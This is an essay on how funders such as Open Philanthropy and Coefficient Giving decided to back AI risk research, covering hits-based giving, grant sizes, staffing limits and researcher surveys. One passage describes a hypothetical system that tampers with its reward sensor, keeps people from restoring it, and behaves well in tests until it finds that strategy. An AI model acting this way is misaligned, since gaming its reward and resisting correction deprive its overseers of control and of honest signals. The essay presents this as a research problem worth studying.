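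The review's technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, were a better guide to useful work than the letter or the applications. They recommended, among other things, research on systems that learn people's values so that programmers don't have to write them down. Two years later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues published their method of learning from human feedback. The advisers had identified a productive line of research before there was a product to improve.

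### The decision of 2016

Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that Open Philanthropy would bet more on AI risk that year than on any other cause. Few grants were ready to make, so the bet was mainly of senior staff's time, which was scarcer than money. He put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He thought the stakes were so much higher than in the policy causes he had considered that they more than made up for a 90% chance that transformative AI would not arrive in that time.

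Tractability had long been his "biggest reservation". He had thought that transformative AI might be more than a century away, and that work on such a distant and poorly understood technology "could easily be futile". In particular, he had worried that today's technical work would be irrelevant to future methods.

He gave two reasons for changing his mind. One was the chance that transformative AI would come within 20 years, which would make current methods more likely to still matter when it arrived. The other was that, after more conversations about open technical problems, he believed a substantial amount of work was worth doing however long the technology took to arrive.

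His main example was a system that learns to maximise a reward, such as the score in a video game. Outside a game, a capable enough system might discover that it could maximise its reward by altering the sensor that reports it and preventing anyone from changing it back. Tests might not reveal this, because the system might behave well until it had learned enough to discover the strategy. In 2016 this was mostly a thought experiment. Researchers have since measured milder forms of reward hacking in ordinary models and reduced them. This supports his view that the problem could be studied, but it doesn't settle whether the work had to begin in 2016, because the models that made the measurements easy arrived years later.

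Open Philanthropy also wanted more people with strong technical backgrounds to think about the risks, and Karnofsky argued that such people could be valuable later even if their first research projects led nowhere. He thought philanthropists were especially well suited to supporting a field steadily while it grew, as Open Philanthropy was already doing in immigration policy. He added that the field would grow best if its members did good and plausibly useful work in the meantime.

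The research training programme now called MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is one example of how early funding can turn out. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the funder first gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was a student side project. It began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

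That result is measurable and came within a few years, but it's harder to say how much of it the grant caused. MATS admits only 4% to 7% of applicants, and people able and interested enough to get in might have entered the field without it. The funder also picked this example because it went well. And the number of people trained is only a proxy, since training them is valuable only if their work reduces the danger.

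Karnofsky listed many reservations. Publicity about AI risk could provoke bad regulation or turn AI researchers against the subject. Well-funded companies might do all the necessary work, or catastrophic accidents might prove easy to prevent. He also feared that he was in an "echo chamber", with his views reinforced by his closest advisers and the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers.

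To guard against this, Open Philanthropy looked for sceptics among AI researchers. It asked for 35 conversations and had held 25 by the time Karnofsky wrote. Most of the researchers had spent little time on the question, but they seemed generally supportive, and fewer were strong sceptics than he had expected. But a few prominent researchers who he thought might be highly sceptical declined to talk. If all ten missing conversations had been with strong sceptics, the sample would have looked very different. Karnofsky treated the exercise as only slightly encouraging, which seems right.

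### Hits-based giving

GiveWell looks for charities whose results donors can check. Karnofsky said in a talk that Open Philanthropy's approach was in some ways the opposite (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Hits-based giving means funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few succeed greatly. Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Hits-based giving* that Open Philanthropy was willing to support work with a more than 90% chance of failure.

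He compared two grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths. The other had a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000:

0.10 × 5,000 = 500

A funder who goes by expected value should be indifferent between a safe grant and a risky one if their expected values are equal. Venture capitalists invest in a similar way, and one huge success can pay for nine failures.

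Philanthropy has had some successes of this size. The Rockefeller Foundation funded the crop research behind the Green Revolution, which some people credit with saving over a billion people from starvation. Katharine McCormick funded crucial early work on the contraceptive pill when others avoided the subject because it was so controversial. Open Philanthropy presented these as examples of large effects, without arguing that every such effect was good. It acknowledged that many other efforts might have failed and been forgotten, but pointed out that few philanthropists were as prominent as these. This only slightly reduces the concern, because each large foundation makes many grants.

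Such a funder gives up several ordinary safeguards. It does not require strong evidence, because strong evidence usually exists only where others have already spent a lot. It also does not defer to expert opinion or expect to convince outsiders in writing, because an idea that is easy to defend has probably attracted other donors.

The funder relies mainly on the judgement of well-informed people. Staff study a field until they know its researchers, its disputes and its other funders. They estimate importance, neglectedness and tractability, then consider how much good a project would do if it fully succeeded and how much harm if it was misguided. Where possible, they back a capable person and attach few conditions to the money. The funder leaves final decisions to a few people because it expects a large committee to choose defensible projects but rarely exceptional ones. Managers question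 staff about weaknesses in the case, hoping the staff have already considered them.

A funder who expects to fail nine times in ten can excuse any failure. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this danger and said its approach differed from arrogance because it would admit uncertainty, study the best counterarguments and respect ordinary ethics. These are good habits, but a funder could have all of them and still choose badly for years.

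Results can provide a check if there are enough of them. Suppose the funder believes each grant has a 10% chance of a great success, while a critic thinks the chance is 1%. The table gives the probability of no great successes, assuming that the grants succeed or fail independently.

| Grants made | If each has a 10% chance | If each has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 30 | 4% | 74% |
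| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |

Ten failures in a row should worry the funder only a little. Fifty should nearly convince it that the critic is right, because a run that long is over 100 times as likely if the critic is right as if the funder is. Each $1 million grant would then be expected to save about 50 lives instead of 500. So failures can still count as evidence against a hits-based funder's estimates, provided the funder makes many grants and says in advance what would count as a success.

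This check is much harder for AI risk work, because nobody can count the catastrophes the work prevents. The grants are also not independent, since many would lose their value together if the field had misunderstood the danger. A funder can count smaller successes, such as a method that developers adopt or a research group that other funders start to support, but it has to choose which to count before it knows which it will achieve. Wildeford (2016), in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, offered $1,500 to anyone who would study the approach's success rate.

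Personal ties add to the problem. Staff who know a field well are often friends with the people who apply for money, and Karnofsky shared a house with people from the effective altruism community. He thought a strict ban on such ties would exclude some of the best ideas, so Open Philanthropy required staff to disclose them to decision-makers and to seek opinions from people who didn't have them. In August 2017, Open Philanthropy stopped writing publicly about personal relationships with grantees. Outsiders can't judge the grants by their results, and they lost one of the few other things they could check.

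Karnofsky also changed his mind to accept this approach. He used to be pessimistic about any project without feedback loops, which let people try something, see how it goes and adjust. He became less strict after examining 100 claimed successes of philanthropy and reading about the history of science. He found that more people than he had expected had been right mainly by reasoning, such as Jeremy Bentham, who argued for the abolition of slavery and equal rights for women. But a list of claimed successes doesn't show how often such projects succeed. Karnofsky still thinks that feedback loops are powerful and that many effective altruists give them too little weight.

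### Why Coefficient Giving sped up

Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in April 2024, and Alexander Berger now runs it. Berger writes in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* that he was initially sceptical that AI risk work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. For several years he expected on some level that AI progress would slow down, but each year it did not. He now treats continued fast progress as most likely, though he notes that expecting past trends to continue is also how financial bubbles form.

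He is more specific about tractability. In early 2025 the technical AI safety team concluded that more capable models had made safety experiments easier. It also thought the field was now limited mainly by money and talent, and no longer by a shortage of promising research ideas. The team's grantmaking rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants.

In the letter, the organisation lists its biggest achievements since it began. It claims over 100,000 lives saved through global health work and better conditions for over 3 billion farm animals. On AI, it says that it "jumpstarted" a field and supported people who went on to do important work. The funder's own summary thus shows the difference that sceptics complain about. Ten years of AI grants had produced researchers and research, but the funder gave no comparable count of people helped.

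In March 2026 Berger warned that grants for AI might not increase dramatically that year, because creating new organisations takes a lot of staff time at first. By September the grants were on course to almost triple. Emily Oehlsen, the president of Coefficient Giving, gave two reasons in her September statement for making larger and faster grants.

The first is that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years. Oehlsen now expects it sooner than she used to because of rapid progress, the rise of AI agents that write software, the revenue of AI companies and her own daily use of AI. She is uncertain about the timing, and thinks most of the work is worth doing even if the technology takes much longer.

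Coefficient Giving's other reason is that it expects a lot of new philanthropic money and wants organisations to be ready to use it well when it arrives. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so Oehlsen thinks money now is worth more than money in two years. For example, a group of 20 people that can grow by at most half each year without losing quality needs nearly three and a half years to reach 80, however much funding it has. The argument would fail if the new money never came, because the larger organisations would then depend on the same few donors. Berger expects much of the new money to come from the AI boom, so some of the new donors may own shares in companies that their grantees need to criticise.

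Coefficient Giving has changed how it makes decisions as well as how much it gives. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got $10 million to help set up an institute where mathematicians would work on AI safety, and Coefficient Giving approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. The grant to Resolution alone is larger than everything the technical team gave in 2025.

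In 2016 Karnofsky promised to seek extensive advice and reflect carefully before making major grants in this field, since well-meant work could easily do harm. There are good reasons to move faster now, because staff know the field far better than they did then and delay is more harmful if little time is left. But larger grants make it harder to learn from failures. A funder can learn much more about whether its judgement is good from the results of two hundred small grants than from the result of one very large grant, and the organisation that the large grant supports may be difficult to close.

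A staff shortage also limits Coefficient Giving's grants. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post on EA Forum, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year for each grantmaker the organisation fails to hire. It routinely hires fewer people than planned, partly because some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at AI companies, and Berger says Coefficient Giving will not match that pay.

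Founders are scarce as well, so Oehlsen has started Project Tailwind to find and fund people who will set up ambitious new organisations. She thinks many employees of leading AI companies could achieve more by founding one.

An employer that is recruiting has a motive to emphasise how badly it needs staff. But if the shortage is real, it also matters to small donors, because an extra dollar does little good when there aren't enough staff to spend the money already available. A small donor who finds a good project that Coefficient Giving has missed contributes both money and the scarcer work of finding the project.

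### Funders who use other rules

GiveWell has continued to put measurable benefits first. It began by looking for charities that were proven, cost-effective and able to use more money. Under that rule, donors can learn what a charity did with earlier gifts before giving again, and GiveWell can stop recommending a charity if its results are disappointing. The rule would also have excluded the Green Revolution when it was still a research project.

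In his 2016 account of how his views had changed, Karnofsky still considered it highly defensible for people with very little time to support GiveWell's recommended charities over more speculative work. He rejected the claim that anyone who cares about future generations must do otherwise. A large foundation can employ people to spend years getting to know a field, but someone who gives once a year has to trust either measured results or a stranger's judgement. It is therefore more reasonable for such a donor to demand measurable results than for a large foundation, even if both agree completely about the danger from AI.

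Some funders leave more of the choice to technical specialists. The Future of Life Institute invited proposals in 2015 and had a panel of experts select the winners. Open Philanthropy contributed money, and Karnofsky wrote that it would not have done so if its non-technical staff had needed to choose them.

The British government works in a similar way. In July 2025 its AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project with £15 million from a coalition of public bodies, companies and charities. The project offers grants of £50,000 to £1 million for research on the problems in its published agenda. Specialists can judge progress on these problems long before anyone knows whether the answers will prevent a catastrophe. This lets officials report progress to taxpayers, but it may exclude researchers who think the agenda is wrong. A hits-based funder is better placed to support them. Anthropic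 and Amazon Web Services, which both sell AI, belong to the coalition, so independent advice on the agenda is important.

A funder can use these rules together. Coefficient Giving funds malaria vaccines and bednets as well as AI research, and about a third of the more than $1 billion it directed in 2025 went to AI work. Berger describes a policy of moving money between causes until the next dollar does roughly equal good in each. Nobody can measure that good directly for AI risk, so the comparison depends on staff judgement.

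### What researchers say about priorities

AI researchers are better placed than most donors to judge whether safety research is possible. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with the level at the time, about 70% of those who answered chose "more" or "much more", up from 49% in a similar survey in 2016.

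This is good evidence that support for the work extends well beyond the people who do it. But the question defined safety research as any research aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, and its examples included preventing bias as well as long-term existential risks. Someone who cared only about bias could sensibly have answered "much more". The question also didn't ask respondents to consider trade-offs, and people tend to want more of most good things until they have to say what should get less. Only about 15% of those invited took part. The answers also date from 2023, and safety papers have since become much more common at leading conferences, so some of the researchers who wanted more may now be satisfied.

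In 2024, FAR AI, a safety research organisation, published *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews with specialists in the field. The interviewer, Euan McLean, found more disagreement about basic questions than he had expected. Many specialists thought the main danger was an AI takeover, but others disputed this. Asked about the field's mistakes, some said it had relied too much on theoretical arguments and been too insular. Karnofsky had made much the same complaints about one institute twelve years earlier.

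The programmer Jeff Kaufman had no such stake in the field when he looked into it in 2017. He spent several weeks reading and talking to researchers, partly to find out whether any useful work was possible yet. He concluded in the *Superintelligence Risk Project* that highly qualified people disagreed enormously about how capable AI systems were, how capable they would soon become and how anyone could influence their development. He was not convinced either way about whether AI risk should be a high priority. He thought that someone with much deeper knowledge of machine learning could make more progress on these questions.

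Someone making a similar inquiry today would have far more evidence to examine, including experiments that reduce deception and incidents involving real agents. His question about whether researchers can do anything useful yet has a clearer answer than it did then, but his questions about how capable systems will become, and how much anyone can influence them, are still open.

Magnus Vinding, a philosopher concerned mainly with reducing suffering, argues against giving AI priority in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2018). In his view, people's power to achieve their goals comes from a whole economy of workers, tools and institutions, which improve together. He therefore doubts that a single AI system will suddenly outgrow the rest of the world and impose its goals. If he is right, the future depends more on society's values and institutions, and work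 on those may do more good than technical work on AI.

Vinding's argument is strongest against the scenario that worried the Singularity Institute, in which one system becomes all-powerful. It is weaker if the danger comes from many systems that companies and governments build into the economy. In that case, changing institutions and making AI safer would overlap considerably, and policy work would do some of both. Someone who shares Vinding's priorities could still prefer other causes, since work on values might also reduce suffering unrelated to AI.

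The people who do AI risk work are a biased sample of those who have considered it. Suppose 1,000 researchers look into the subject and 100 of them decide that they can do something useful. If those 100 join the field and the other 900 return to their previous work, everyone surveyed in the field will believe the work is useful, although nine in ten of the people who looked into it were unconvinced. Few of the 900 will write an essay explaining why. Sceptics who have built careers on other research are also a biased sample, as are company employees whose pay depends on AI.

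Karnofsky's and Berger's accounts are more informative than most because both began as doubters and have described what changed their minds. However, they worked among people who already took AI risk seriously, and funders who considered work on it and decided against funding it have seldom published their reasons in such detail.
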